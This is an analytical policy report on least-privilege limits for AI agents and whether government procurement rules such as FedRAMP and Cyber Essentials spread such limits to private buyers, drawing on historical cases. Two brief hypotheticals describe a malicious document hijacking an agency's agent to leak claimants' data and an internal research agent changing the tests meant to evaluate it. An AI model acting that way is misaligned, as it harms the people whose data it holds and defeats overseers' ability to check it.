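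A buyer can do a little of this checking without special authority. If the vendor uses AI agents but the report's access section doesn't mention non-user accounts, the auditor may have worked from a general template. The buyer can also ask the vendor how many agents the auditor sampled, and if the vendor can't answer, its agents probably weren't audited.

### When a private audit becomes a government requirement

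Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 is a law, and nobody fines a company under either scheme. If a SOC 2 auditor finds that a control failed, the auditor records the failure in the report, and customers decide what to do about it. An ISO certification body can withhold or withdraw a certificate. A company that doesn't need business from customers who require an audit can skip it.

According to AICPA, auditors generally don't use the SOC 2 criteria to report on compliance with laws, regulations or contracts, which calls for a different kind of examination. If the benefits office writes its agent's six permissions into the contract, it can't assume that a clean SOC 2 report means the vendor has respected them.

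A public buyer or regulator can put government force behind SOC 2 and ISO 27001 by making them a condition of something a company wants. FedRAMP does this by accepting recent SOC 2 Type 2 reports in its lowest class, so a private auditor's work helps a company sell to federal agencies. The Pentagon might do something similar if it adopts its task force's idea of crediting work done under other security frameworks.

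FedRAMP's lowest class does not include the program's own least-privilege indicators. For an AI service in that class, the SOC 2 auditor's tests under CC6.3 may be the only independent evidence on least privilege that an agency has. The agency should read those tests before it connects the service to its files, and check that they covered the AI agents as well as the vendor's employees.

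## Earlier purchasing requirements and how far they spread

Governments used their own purchases to change what the computer industry sells long before AI agents existed. In the 1980s the US Defense Department wanted access controls in the operating systems it bought, and it hoped other customers would want them too. Later purchasing requirements included a federal rule on networking products, a British security certificate and Californian cities' rules on green buildings. Some of these requirements changed what other buyers bought, and one failed almost completely.

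### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s many people could use one large computer at the same time, which was a problem for the military. The Air Force's transport command, for example, wanted people without security clearance to use the same machines that held its classified missions. An expert panel told the Defense Department that no existing system could do this safely. The department spent most of the 1970s paying contractors to develop secure systems, then decided instead to publish security criteria and have computer companies submit their ordinary commercial products for evaluation.

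*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a detailed, well-informed history by a participant. Lipner worked on the Air Force's early projects and reviewed the Orange Book's criteria before publication.

The criteria came out in August 1983 and became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. They sorted products into classes from D, the lowest, to A1. For class C2, an operating system had to let users control who could open their files and record security events. It also had to ensure that new files contained no data left over from deleted ones. From class B1 upwards, the system had to label files by classification and enforce the labels, so that a program handling secret data couldn't copy it into a file that uncleared users could read. Security specialists call this mandatory security, because users can't override it.

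Class C2 supported least privilege without requiring it. An organization could use the controls to give each person access to only the files they needed, or it could let everyone open every file.

The department expected vendors to reach C2 quickly, add labels to reach B1, and then build the more secure systems it wanted. Its staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels." By 1990, vendors had completed 12 evaluations at C2 and only three products had reached B1. Two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher.

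Evaluations were also harder than vendors had expected. An early draft of the criteria listed IBM's security add-on RACF as a likely C2 product, but RACF received only C1 in 1984. People at the time attributed this to the rule on leftover data, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the computer too much. A competing product, ACF2, met the rule and received C2. Evaluators later demanded design documents that the criteria for C2 barely mentioned. Vendors hired people to write these documents, which their own developers had little use for.

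In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluators completed 30 evaluations across all classes from 1984 to 1992 and 46 from 1993 to 1998, with a peak of 17 in 1994. These totals count new versions of the same product separately, so they overstate the number of products.

Most major vendors submitted their standard operating system for C2 evaluation, so private customers such as banks got the same controls as government agencies that bought the same system. According to Lipner, government customers eventually found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that hadn't been through a C2 evaluation.

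Mandatory security had no such success. Commercial customers didn't want its security labels, and even military users struggled with them. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, an e-mail system built on the official security model was almost unusable. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product. IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers and then gave it to a consulting company instead of continuing to sell it.

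The scheme ended partly because it accepted only American vendors. Other countries set up their own evaluations, so a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through evaluation twice. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book in 1999. By then, independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products held up no better than the rest. In 2014 the American part of the Common Criteria decided that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost, and limited them to tests of particular features.

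The evaluation records are good evidence of what vendors submitted, but not of what they would have done without the policy. C2's features are common today, but Lipner leaves open whether they would have appeared anyway. Lipner judges the policy negatively overall, because government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products and some of the access features it paid for went unused.

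### GOSIP, the networking mandate

In the 1980s, buyers of computer networks faced a confusing choice of protocols, the rules machines use to exchange data. International standards bodies were developing a new family of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), but many networks already ran on TCP/IP, the internet's protocols. The federal government was one of TCP/IP's biggest users.

The government chose OSI. According to *History of Computer Communications*, representatives of 19 government organizations worked from September 1986 on a common specification, the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), hoping to coordinate their purchases and get products that worked together. *GOSIP Overview* records that it became a federal standard on 15 February 1989 and that enforcement began on 15 August 1990. From then on, agencies had to specify GOSIP whenever they bought new networking products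 or services or made major upgrades.

The mandate covered what agencies bought but left them free to run something else. Many network administrators resisted the policy and kept their TCP/IP networks, pointing out that nothing in it prohibited this, according to a historical paper that Purvy (2022) quotes in *GOSIP & compliance*, a message to an internet history mailing list. In the same discussion, Andy (2022) was sure that one GOSIP plan had gone on a shelf as soon as it met the requirement to have a plan.

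Outside the federal government, buyers had even less reason to switch. Crocker (2022), who managed engineers at a networking software company in the late 1980s, remembers building OSI products alongside TCP/IP ones. Support for OSI was strongest in Europe, yet Europe was also a major source of the company's TCP/IP revenue.

Even the internet's engineers took the mandate seriously at first. In August 1990, the month enforcement began, Cerf and Mills (1990) described in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* how they could help integrate OSI into the internet. But the plan let OSI and TCP/IP coexist, so nobody had to give up TCP/IP.

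A network is more useful when more people are on it, so TCP/IP's head start was a large advantage. A company that chose OSI would have bought newer, less proven products and had fewer others to connect with. Federal purchases could create some demand for OSI products, but they couldn't make other buyers abandon a network that already worked.

The outcome is certain, since the internet still runs on TCP/IP. The evidence on why agencies ignored the spirit of the rule is weaker. The dates and requirements come from documents of the time, but much of the rest comes from people recalling events more than 30 years later.

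### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials comes closest to the least-privilege requirements for AI. The government launched this certificate in June 2014 and requires it for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain IT products and services. A certified organization must have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, malware protection, prompt security updates and user access control.

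The access rule limits accounts to authorized individuals and lets them reach "only those applications, computers and networks the user needs to carry out their role". This is a least-privilege rule, but a loose one for an AI agent, because it bases access on a person's role instead of a particular task.

For the standard certificate, the organization completes a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organization's systems. Both certificates last a year.

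#### How many organizations have it?

The number of certificates has grown quickly, from about 500 a month in January 2017 to more than 3,500 a month in February 2024. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), a security company's analysis of official data, counts 46,245 certificates from July 2025 to June 2026. Of these, 15,185 went on to Plus. The total is equivalent to about:

- 52% of large employers, with at least 250 staff
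- 24% of medium-sized firms
- 7.4% of small firms
- 1.4% of micro firms, which have fewer than ten staff.

In early 2023, the share of businesses with a certificate was about 31% for large businesses and 13% for medium-sized ones. These shares are probably a little high, because charities, universities and public bodies also get certificates but aren't in the count of businesses.

After almost ten years of the scheme, fewer than 1% of more than 5 million eligible organizations had a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The share is still below 1%, though most eligible organizations are tiny. SC Media UK's *Cyber Essentials Adoption Increases in 2025* reports that three-quarters of the standard certificates issued in the first quarter of 2025 were renewals.

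#### Why organizations get certified

The official evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), surveyed 606 organizations that had a certificate or used to have one. When asked their main reason for first getting it, 35% named a contractual requirement, the most common answer. Another 17% named a customer's requirement, 19% wanted to reassure customers, and only 16% wanted to improve their own security.

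On average, a third of the contracts these organizations had signed in the past year required the certificate, so some private buyers have probably adopted the government's rule, but most have not. Only 16% of the organizations required their own suppliers to be certified, and 51% did not require it and were not considering it. Officials and industry representatives told the evaluators that people rarely talked about the scheme outside public contracts. An interviewee from one very small business said that "the government approach of asking nicely is not working."

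Large private buyers could change this. The NCSC, the government's cyber security centre, has issued a joint statement with leading banks to promote the certificate among suppliers. It also describes a wealth management company that made Plus compulsory for its partner firms and then saw around 80% fewer security incidents. That is encouraging, but it comes from one company, and other changes in the same period could explain part of the fall.

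Some organizations use the Cyber Essentials rules without paying for the certificate. Among organizations that had never held one, 13% had used the scheme's published guidance to improve their security. The government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* found that the share of businesses that say they adhere to Cyber Essentials rose from 23% to 30% between its last two rounds. Nobody checks these claims, so some may be wrong.

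#### Does the certificate work?

The five protections themselves have reasonable evidence behind them. In research by Such and colleagues, cited by Pye Tait Consulting, they dealt with 99% of a sample of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 smaller companies, they fully dealt with only 69% of the weaknesses found and partly dealt with another 29%.

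It is harder to tell whether certification makes an organization safer. Pye Tait Consulting compared certificate holders with 516 organizations that had never held a certificate. The firm reached most of the second group by telephone, and only 6% of those it called took part. It weighted the answers so that the two groups were similar in size and location, but could not match the groups on anything else, such as how much each organization already spent on security.

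Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the protections had made them safer. But when asked how fully they would have put the access rules in place without the certificate, they gave an average score of 8.4 out of 10. If that score is right, the certificate changed very little about access. The evaluators suspect that organizations overestimate what they would have done on their own. That is plausible, but the same overconfidence could affect the 82% figure.

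Ministers prefer to say that certified organizations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. According to the NCSC, that figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate. An earlier version, based on claims in 2022, was 80%.

As with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, careful organizations may simply be more likely to get certified. Suppose the certificate had no effect. Every certified firm is careful, and 1 in 1,000 makes a claim each year. Half of the uncertified firms are just as careful, but the other half are careless and make claims at a rate of 20 in 1,000. The uncertified firms would then average 10.5 claims per 1,000, and the certified firms would make about 90% fewer claims.

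A twentyfold difference between careful and careless firms is extreme, so the certificate probably does some good, but the insurance figure can't show how much. The free policy is also limited to organizations with a turnover below £20 million, so the figure is weak evidence about the large employers where the certificate is most common.

The government can't check the figure against its own records, because it holds no data on whether certified organizations had reported an incident in the previous year, a minister told Parliament in December 2025 (Narayan, 2025). A better study would record incidents at similar firms before and after some of them got certified.

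### Green buildings in California

The best evidence that government purchasing can influence private buyers comes from construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied Californian cities that required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard. The rules didn't apply to private developers. Most of the rules specified LEED, a certificate from the nonprofit US Green Building Council that awards points for features such as water efficiency and better materials.

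Simply comparing cities with and without these rules would have been misleading. Cities with the rules were larger, richer, better educated and more interested in the environment, so their developers might have built more green buildings anyway.

Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared similar cities. They grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough sign of residents' environmental tastes. They kept only the groups that had both cities with a rule and cities without one. Within each group, they weighted the cities so that the two sides counted equally. If a group had two cities with rules and eight without, each of the eight counted as a quarter of a city.

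This left 26 cities with rules and 180 without. After matching, the two groups were also similar in income, education and solar installations, which Simcoe and Toffel hadn't used to match them. They excluded the four largest cities, which had no good match, and seven cities whose rules also covered private buildings.

#### The size of the effect

By 2008, cities with a rule had 2.1 more private LEED registrations for each year the rule had been in force. The matched cities averaged 7.4 registrations in total, so each year of the rule added almost 30% of that. Developers register a building when they intend to certify it, and certification usually follows two or three years later.

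The effect also crossed city boundaries. Cities without a rule that bordered a city with one gained 12% more private registrations per year of exposure than their own matched group. This helps rule out the explanation that officials in cities with rules were giving green projects faster permits.

The effect seems to have spread through architects, engineers and contractors, who can pass an exam to become LEED Accredited Professionals. For each year a rule was in force, a city gained about nine more of these professionals, or 22% of the average total, though this estimate is less certain. Before the rules, developers may have hesitated to plan green buildings because few local architects knew the standard, while architects saw little reason to learn it without clients. The city's own projects gave architects their first clients for green buildings.

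Simcoe and Toffel tested two other explanations. If the rules had worked by raising awareness of LEED, the effect should have been larger in cities with greener residents. If they had worked by lowering existing suppliers' prices, the effect should have been larger in small cities, where competition is weaker. The effect was not larger in either group of cities.

#### How strong is the evidence?

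The matching makes this study much more convincing than a before-and-after figure, but it accounts only for differences the researchers could measure. An active local builders' association, for example, might have promoted both the city's rule and private green buildings.

Simcoe and Toffel also followed each city over time, and this method gave weaker results. Private registrations still grew faster after a rule, but in the cities with rules the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The difference was clearer in neighbouring cities, but professionals there had already been getting accredited faster before the rule took effect. They may have been following the public debate about the rule, or the area may have been changing for other reasons.

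Construction is also an unusually favourable market for government purchasing requirements to spread to private buyers. Government pays for about a quarter of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, owners of certified buildings can charge rents 3% to 5% higher, and LEED was becoming the dominant standard at the time. Simcoe and Toffel warn against assuming the same effect where the government buys less, private buyers gain little, or the standard is already mature. They did not measure whether the additional certified buildings saved energy.

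### When a requirement spreads

The table separates the Orange Book's C2 class from its mandatory security, because the two had such different results.

| Requirement | Same product for everyone? | Suppliers or assessors that others could use? | Cost to other buyers | Stronger rival? | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 access controls | Yes | Yes, the main vendors | Low | No | Wide |
| Mandatory security | Usually a separate version | Few | High, because it was awkward to use | Ordinary systems | Very little |
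| GOSIP | No, vendors also sold TCP/IP | Some | High, with few others to connect to | TCP/IP | Very little |
| Cyber Essentials | Yes, one certificate serves all customers | Yes, over 340 certification bodies | Modest for large firms, harder for small ones | ISO 27001, for some | Wide among large firms only |
| Green building rules | No, each building is separate | Yes, local architects and contractors | Partly repaid through rent | No clear one | Moderate |

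The clearest comparison is between C2 and mandatory security, two parts of the Orange Book scheme run by the same officials, with the same evaluators and largely the same vendors. C2 spread because vendors built its controls into a single product for all buyers, and removing them for commercial customers would have been extra work. Mandatory security needed a separate version, so vendors could drop it when sales were poor.

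A certificate can work the same way. A company that improves its network to win one government contract normally uses that network for all its customers, so the others benefit without asking. But if the company can keep its government work on a separate network, its other customers may not benefit.

The Californian study shows that a purchasing requirement can spread between buyers of different products if they share suppliers and assessors. The developer of a private office block, for example, can hire an architect who learned the green building standard while working on a city hall. Cyber Essentials has built up a similar pool of more than 900 assessors at over 340 firms, about three times as many firms as CMMC has. The Orange Book did little to create a shared pool of suppliers and assessors, because government teams carried out the evaluations and wouldn't accept foreign products.

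**Low burden on other buyers** covers both money and inconvenience. C2 barely affected customers who weren't interested in it, while mandatory security inconvenienced everyone. For green buildings, certification fees were small and higher rents repaid some of the construction cost. Cyber Essentials is a mixed case. Certified organizations complained most about the cost of the changes they had to make, and very small firms often have nobody on staff who knows how to make them. These problems, and the small number of micro firms that bid for government contracts, probably explain much of the gap between large and micro firms.

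GOSIP is the main example of a requirement that lost to **a stronger rival**. It was compulsory, official and international, but TCP/IP was already in use. A rival matters less when buyers can easily have both. For example, about a quarter of the Cyber Essentials holders in the official survey also had an ISO 27001 certificate. The requirements of the two schemes overlap less than a buyer might expect. Of 53 organizations with ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% reported that they met only some of the five protections in Cyber Essentials.

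These conditions fit the cases well, but four programs are too few to test them properly, and successes and failures are always easier to explain afterwards. The conditions also overlap. GOSIP had a strong rival and a high cost to other buyers largely for the same reason, so we can't tell from its history which did more damage.

A requirement can also spread without changing what people do. Some customers had C2 controls and never used them, just as some agencies bought OSI products and kept running TCP/IP. Organizations that buy AI agents could likewise leave the permission settings unchanged. Of the four programs, only Cyber Essentials requires an organization to report every year how it has set up its own accounts, and only the Plus certificate requires an outsider to test whether that report is accurate.

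## How far AI access limits reach beyond government buyers

The Orange Book's C2 access controls reached banks because computer makers sold banks and agencies the same operating systems. Google likewise puts agencies on largely the same cloud as its other customers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft run separate versions for government. If a vendor builds an access limit only into its government version, a hospital that buys the ordinary version doesn't get it.

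### One product or two?

| Company | Government product | Relation to the commercial product |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and API for FedRAMP | Same main models, separate workspaces and API address, fewer features |
| Anthropic | Claude for Government | Same desktop application, separate certified environment, no web or mobile access |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 in several government clouds | Separate clouds, with some features arriving later |
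| Google | Gemini for Government | Shared cloud, with special settings for government use |

OpenAI runs its government version with "additional access restrictions and feature controls" compared with the standard business product. In the web version, for example, ChatGPT searches pages that OpenAI has already stored instead of the live web. If a malicious document took over the benefits office's agent, the agent couldn't use the search tool to send a claimant's details to an attacker's website. A company that buys ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise gains nothing from these restrictions. The two versions are so separate that an agency moving from one to the other has to upload its files again by hand.

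Federal agencies and other customers can use the same models. Kelley reports that GPT-5.6 reached federal customers one day after its public release on 9 July 2026. If federal demands led OpenAI to train its models to resist malicious instructions better, every customer would probably benefit. Limits on which files and tools a model can use need not reach every customer, because they are part of the software around the model, which OpenAI can vary from one customer to another.

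Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) describes a desktop program built on the same application that commercial customers use, but with the model running in a certified government environment. A department's administrators can set what Claude may connect to, and the offices below them start from those settings. Two people must approve sensitive operations on Anthropic's side.

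Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's main business product, has no FedRAMP certificate. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, the company is seeking one through FedRAMP 20x but has no confirmed date. If it succeeds, agencies and private companies could buy the same certified product, and any control Anthropic added to satisfy an assessor would probably apply to both.

Microsoft (2026) began selling Agent 365, its program for tracking and restricting AI agents, to commercial customers on 1 May, either separately or as part of an office suite called E7. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1*, reports that E7 was not ready for government customers at that time, and that Microsoft scheduled a government suite, G7, for October. If G7 includes the same agent controls, agencies had to wait five months for them. Federal purchasing is very unlikely to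 have been the main reason Microsoft built a product that it sold to commercial customers first. Features can also vary within the government market. Jones (2026), in *Continuing our momentum*, describes Microsoft extending its AI assistant in stages across three separate government clouds.

Rison and Hin (2025), in *Gemini in Workspace apps and the Gemini app are first to achieve*, present Google's shared cloud as an advantage over the dedicated government clouds of other providers, and promise agencies the same features at the same pace as commercial customers. They work for Google, so this is partly a sales argument. In FedScoop's *Google earns FedRAMP High authorization for more than 100 additional commercial services*, a Google official explains that encryption keeps government data apart, so the company doesn't need separate machines. Under this model, a permission control that Google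 builds for agencies already runs on the system its other customers use.

### FedRAMP's advice on separate versions

FedRAMP briefly planned to discourage agencies from asking for separate government versions. In its May 2026 preview, it recommended that agencies encourage commercial cloud services "without incentivizing government-specific services". FedRAMP left this line out of the final rules for agencies, which took effect on 4 July, and had not restored it by late October.

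The principle remains in the White House budget office's policy on the program. FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section II. Vision* reproduces the instruction that FedRAMP should not encourage or require vendors to create separate federal products. The budget office expected vendors to carry security improvements made for FedRAMP into their core services, "benefiting all customers". FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* repeats the goal for cloud providers. But the instruction applies only to FedRAMP, so an agency can still prefer a government-only product. The missing line would only have been a recommendation, so its loss matters less than what FedRAMP does to make separate versions unnecessary.

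There has been some progress toward moving agencies off separate government versions. FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section IX. Implementation* gave the General Services Administration until 25 July 2025 to produce a plan for encouraging agencies to leave government-specific infrastructure. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) then addressed one of the largest incentives for separate versions. A provider with a government customer had to ask permission before changing its own service, so a company that improved its product every week would rather keep that customer on a separate copy. Under the newer process, the provider gives notice instead, and FedRAMP hoped that most holders of the older Rev5 certificates would adopt it by the end of 2026.

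Some agencies may not want to share a cloud with commercial customers. According to LexBlog, they are likely to see government-only clouds as more secure. That view is reasonable for access by the vendor's own staff, because a separate environment makes it easier to control which engineers can reach federal data. But Microsoft's use of engineers based in China shows that a separate cloud doesn't guarantee such control. A single product for everyone wouldn't necessarily spread the government's tight limits on vendor staff to other customers, because the vendor could save money by applying the commercial limits to the government instead.

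### Building a control and using it

Vendors have built controls that fit least privilege well. Microsoft's Agent 365 gives each AI agent its own identity, and the company says customers can limit agents' access "to only the resources they need". These controls are right for an office whose agent works through a caseworker's login with 40 permissions.

It is much less clear how many customers use these tools to remove permissions. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents since May. That is the vendor's own count, and registering an agent only puts it on a list, whether or not it has unnecessary permissions. Microsoft's partners sell help with "right-sizing permissions", which suggests that many customers don't manage it alone.

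Cost is another obstacle. Agent 365 costs $15 a month for each person who manages agents or uses them for work, so a company with 1,000 such people would pay $180,000 a year to buy it separately. A firm that doesn't pay gets less help finding agents that already have too much access.

Agencies can still have work to do after a product is certified. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists features that remain available in an agency's project even though FedRAMP hasn't authorized them. The agency may need to switch some of them off by hand, app by app. It can't disable others, so Google advises training employees not to use them. Written rules like this work poorly for AI agents. A machine shop, for example, can't rely on telling its agent to stay out of the drawings folder.

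FedRAMP's rules oblige an agency to configure the product's security settings, but a private company using the same product has no such duty. Anthropic has published its configuration guide for the government version, so a bank's security team could copy the settings that the bank's own version also offers.

Access controls therefore spread more easily than the practice of using them. Vendors compete by adding controls, and one engineering team can deliver a control to millions of users. Each customer then has to decide what every agent is for and remove the permissions it doesn't need. Parkinson and colleagues describe accounts that left most of their permissions unused, and those accounts were on cloud services that already let customers restrict access.

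### Through contractors

Federal requirements reach private companies through contractors. The Pentagon's suppliers, for example, must use a FedRAMP-certified or equivalent cloud service for controlled information. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes this as a requirement "in theory". Few people are checking compliance now that outside CMMC assessments are suspended.

Anthropic sells Claude for Government to contractors as well as agencies, and Google Cloud offers Gemini for Government to research institutions and to state, local and tribal governments.

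The requirement has even affected a commercial product, Claude Enterprise. Anthropic offers customers a letter in which a third party attests that the product complies with NIST SP 800-171 Revision 3, whose least-privilege requirement is broader than the one CMMC still uses. The letter covers the service that all Claude Enterprise customers use, whether or not they have defence contracts. However, it is available only under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic says it is neither a government authorization nor a CMMC certificate. The letter also covers only Anthropic's service, so it can't show how many of a customer's files an agent can open.

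Contract requirements usually apply only to the parts of a company that handle sensitive data. If an engineering firm has 500 employees and 30 of them work on a Navy contract, it can buy Claude for Government for those 30, since the product has no minimum number of seats, and let the other 470 use any agent they like. The GSA clause for language models is even less restrictive, because it normally doesn't apply when a contractor uses a model only in its internal systems.

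The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic has a similar boundary. By Anthropic's account, a federal court in California ruled one of the two supply chain risk designations unlawful on 27 August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The surviving designation applies to Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts, so contractors can keep using Claude in the rest of their business. A rule about AI permissions is unlikely to reach further into that business than a ban on the supplier does.

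Of the ways these limits spread beyond government, this is probably the strongest for getting a private company to change its own systems, because the company could lose a contract. It covers only part of the company, and for now it relies mostly on the company's own statement that it complies.

### States and other governments

American states can rely on federal certification instead of running their own assessments. Texas requires state agencies and public universities to use products certified under its TX-RAMP program for many cloud services, and it accepts a FedRAMP certificate in place of a separate state review. GovRAMP, a nonprofit called StateRAMP until 2025, offers state and local governments a similar shared assessment, which uses NIST's control catalogue and has a faster route for products that FedRAMP has already approved.

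These programs make a certificate more valuable because one assessment can qualify a product for several markets, but they don't make the certificate's requirements stricter. A Texas benefits office with a certified assistant would still have to reduce the assistant's permissions itself.

States can also buy AI without FedRAMP, the federal security authorization. Anthropic recommends Claude Enterprise for government uses that don't require it. California's state bodies, cities and counties can buy Claude through an agreement that the state's technology department administers. For these buyers, the contract and their own security offices matter more than FedRAMP.

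In the European Union, public buyers can use model contract clauses for AI, which procurement specialists prepared with the European Commission's support and updated in March 2025. One version covers systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version covers other systems. The high-risk version follows the Act's requirements on matters such as human oversight, record-keeping and cybersecurity.

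The clauses are voluntary and contain no equivalent of AC-6, but they have an annex where the buyer describes the system and its intended purpose. A Dutch benefits office could describe the task narrowly there and attach a list of six permissions, though nothing stops it from describing the task broadly. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will change products more than the clauses will, because it applies to suppliers whether or not a public body is the customer. The clauses add most when a buyer uses them to ask for something the law doesn't require.

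### Private buyers and insurers

Large companies can ask AI vendors for the same limits as a government can, and Microsoft's decision to launch Agent 365 commercially suggests that many want them. Independent figures on how often buyers ask suppliers what their AI agents are permitted to do are hard to find. The best comparison is Cyber Essentials, which few certified organizations require of their own suppliers. Buyers seem to care more about the software they run than about the accounts inside a supplier's business, probably because they see the software every day but see those accounts only in an audit report.

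Insurers have a more direct interest, since they pay when a customer's security fails. Applications for cyber insurance commonly ask about administrator accounts and multi-factor login, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. A customer that answers wrongly can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to use multi-factor login for administrator access when it protected only its firewall that way. The company agreed to give up the policy.

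An insurer could likewise ask how many AI agents a company runs, whether each has its own account, and which ones can send money or delete records. The company behind the AIUC-1 certificate also arranges insurance for AI agents, so an agent's permissions could affect both the certificate and the cover.

Questions on an insurance application are a weak check on what a company's AI agents can access. The insurer usually asks once a year and investigates only after a large claim, while a company can give an agent a new permission in seconds. The person completing the form may not know about every agent, such as one used by the sales team. Insurers also compete for customers, so one that asks many extra questions about agents may lose business to one that asks fewer.

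### How large a customer is the government?

The federal government employs about 2 million civilians, out of roughly 160 million people with jobs in the United States, so it makes up just over 1% of the possible American market for software priced by the user. Claude Enterprise costs $20 a month per seat before usage charges. Even if every federal civilian employee had a seat, which is unrealistic, those seats would bring in $480 million a year, or about 2.4% of the more than $20 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI alone reported at the end of 2025.

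Agencies have actually paid far less for access. OpenAI charges them no platform fee under its federal deal and takes 50% off eligible usage. The reseller Carahsoft offered Anthropic's products to all branches of government for $1 until 10 August 2026, according to its page *OneGov Initiative*. Companies that sell at these prices presumably want something else, such as future paid contracts or the reputation that comes with government use. That gives agencies some bargaining power, but a vendor loses very little revenue by giving up a $1 deal.

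Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows that a very large AI company can afford to turn down a federal customer when it cares enough about the subject. Those terms concerned weapons and surveillance, though. Terms about unused permissions would be much easier to accept, and many vendors would agree to them for less money.

State and local governments employ about 20 million people, ten times as many as the federal civilian workforce. The three levels of government account for nearly 14% of American jobs. Many of those employees are teachers or police officers who may never manage an AI agent, so government's share of likely users could differ from that figure. But if the states asked for the same permission controls as the federal government, vendors would have a much better reason to build them into the ordinary product. The states accept FedRAMP certificates, which makes this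 coordination easier.

The number of certified products is also small. FedRAMP had approved fewer than 500 cloud services of all kinds by July 2025, while M-24-15 calls for a marketplace that lets agencies work with "many thousands". Most software companies have therefore never had to meet a FedRAMP requirement on access. The program reaches more people than these figures suggest, because the few AI companies with the most users are among those seeking certification.

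### Does certification favour large vendors?

A certificate costs a small company a larger share of its income than it costs Google. If only large vendors can afford one, agencies will have fewer choices, and a requirement meant to improve security could mainly protect the companies already in the market from competition.

FedRAMP 20x lets a provider apply directly to the program. Under Rev5, a provider could need an agency sponsor, which a start-up with no government customers would struggle to find. Agencies also can't normally insist on a particular type of certificate or a particular way of getting it, so a small vendor with a 20x certificate rarely has to get a Rev5 one as well. Many small software companies already have the SOC 2 report that FedRAMP accepts for its lowest class.

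OpenAI used this direct route, and FedRAMP listed one agency authorization in OpenAI's marketplace entry. This shows that a vendor doesn't need many federal sponsors, though OpenAI's experience is a poor guide to what a 20-person company can afford.

The new rules also impose costs. In *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP tells providers with the older certificates to replace their Word and Excel documents with data that software can read, and to buy or build compliance tools to produce it. It also calls for "meaningful investment" in finding and fixing weaknesses. A small company with one modern product may find automation cheaper than writing hundreds of pages, while one with older systems could pay for both automation and documents during the change. FedRAMP plans to update the rules every year, which suits companies with permanent compliance staff.

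FedRAMP has cut some of the burden on providers by removing most of the values it used to set for their security controls. Providers now choose many of these values, and FedRAMP encourages them to compete on quality. This could help small vendors, but two certified services may now differ more in how strictly they limit access, and a busy agency may not notice the difference.

Some companies can avoid part of the cost of certification by using another company's certificate. Anthropic's government product appears in the FedRAMP marketplace under Palantir's name because it runs on a Palantir platform. This kind of arrangement could save a smaller company months of work, but it would have to pay fees and depend on a larger firm that may also be a competitor.

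The objection is strongest for the higher classes. It is weaker for Class A, but Class A omits the least-privilege indicators. The cheap federal deals may harm small vendors more than certification does, because a start-up can't sell its only product for $1.

The cost of getting certified also affects how far access limits spread. A large company can afford to maintain a separate government version with its own controls. A small company that seeks certification will more often certify the product it already sells, so its private customers also get the fixes that certification required. Making certification affordable for small vendors should therefore help least privilege reach private buyers, as long as the affordable certification class requires it.

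### Who stays outside

FedRAMP covers cloud services that handle federal information on an agency's behalf. It excludes even some government systems, such as one that a single agency runs on rented cloud infrastructure for its own use. AC-6 can still apply to those systems through the agency's ordinary security process. Government buyers impose no comparable rule on four large groups.

Consumers grant whatever permissions an app requests. Someone who connects a personal assistant to a mailbox and a bank account has no purchasing department and no power to negotiate. Consumers may benefit when a company adds a control to all its products, but the company chooses the default setting, and people who routinely approve permission prompts are unlikely to change it.

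**Companies that run open-weight models themselves** may have no AI vendor to put under contract. Anyone can download such a model, install it on a private server and give it an administrator's password. Renting the computers from a certified cloud doesn't change much. Google offers more than 200 models, including open-source ones, but makes customers responsible for securing any outside model they deploy themselves, and a customer with no government contracts can decide what counts as secure.

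**Companies' internal agents** often run without the company's knowledge. Microsoft, which sells a product to address this problem, says that employees install agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code on their own devices and that many of these run unmanaged. A SOC 2 auditor might find them if they interact with the service being audited. At a private company that nobody audits, they can run for years with access to everything its employees can open.

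**AI developers' own research systems** may be the most important omission, because developers have models they haven't yet released. An experimental agent inside an AI company might be able to read the code that trains the next model, start jobs on thousands of processors, or change the tests meant to evaluate it. Such an agent handles no federal information and isn't for sale. OpenAI's FedRAMP certificate covers ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, and an assessor of those products has no reason to list the permissions of a research agent on a separate network.

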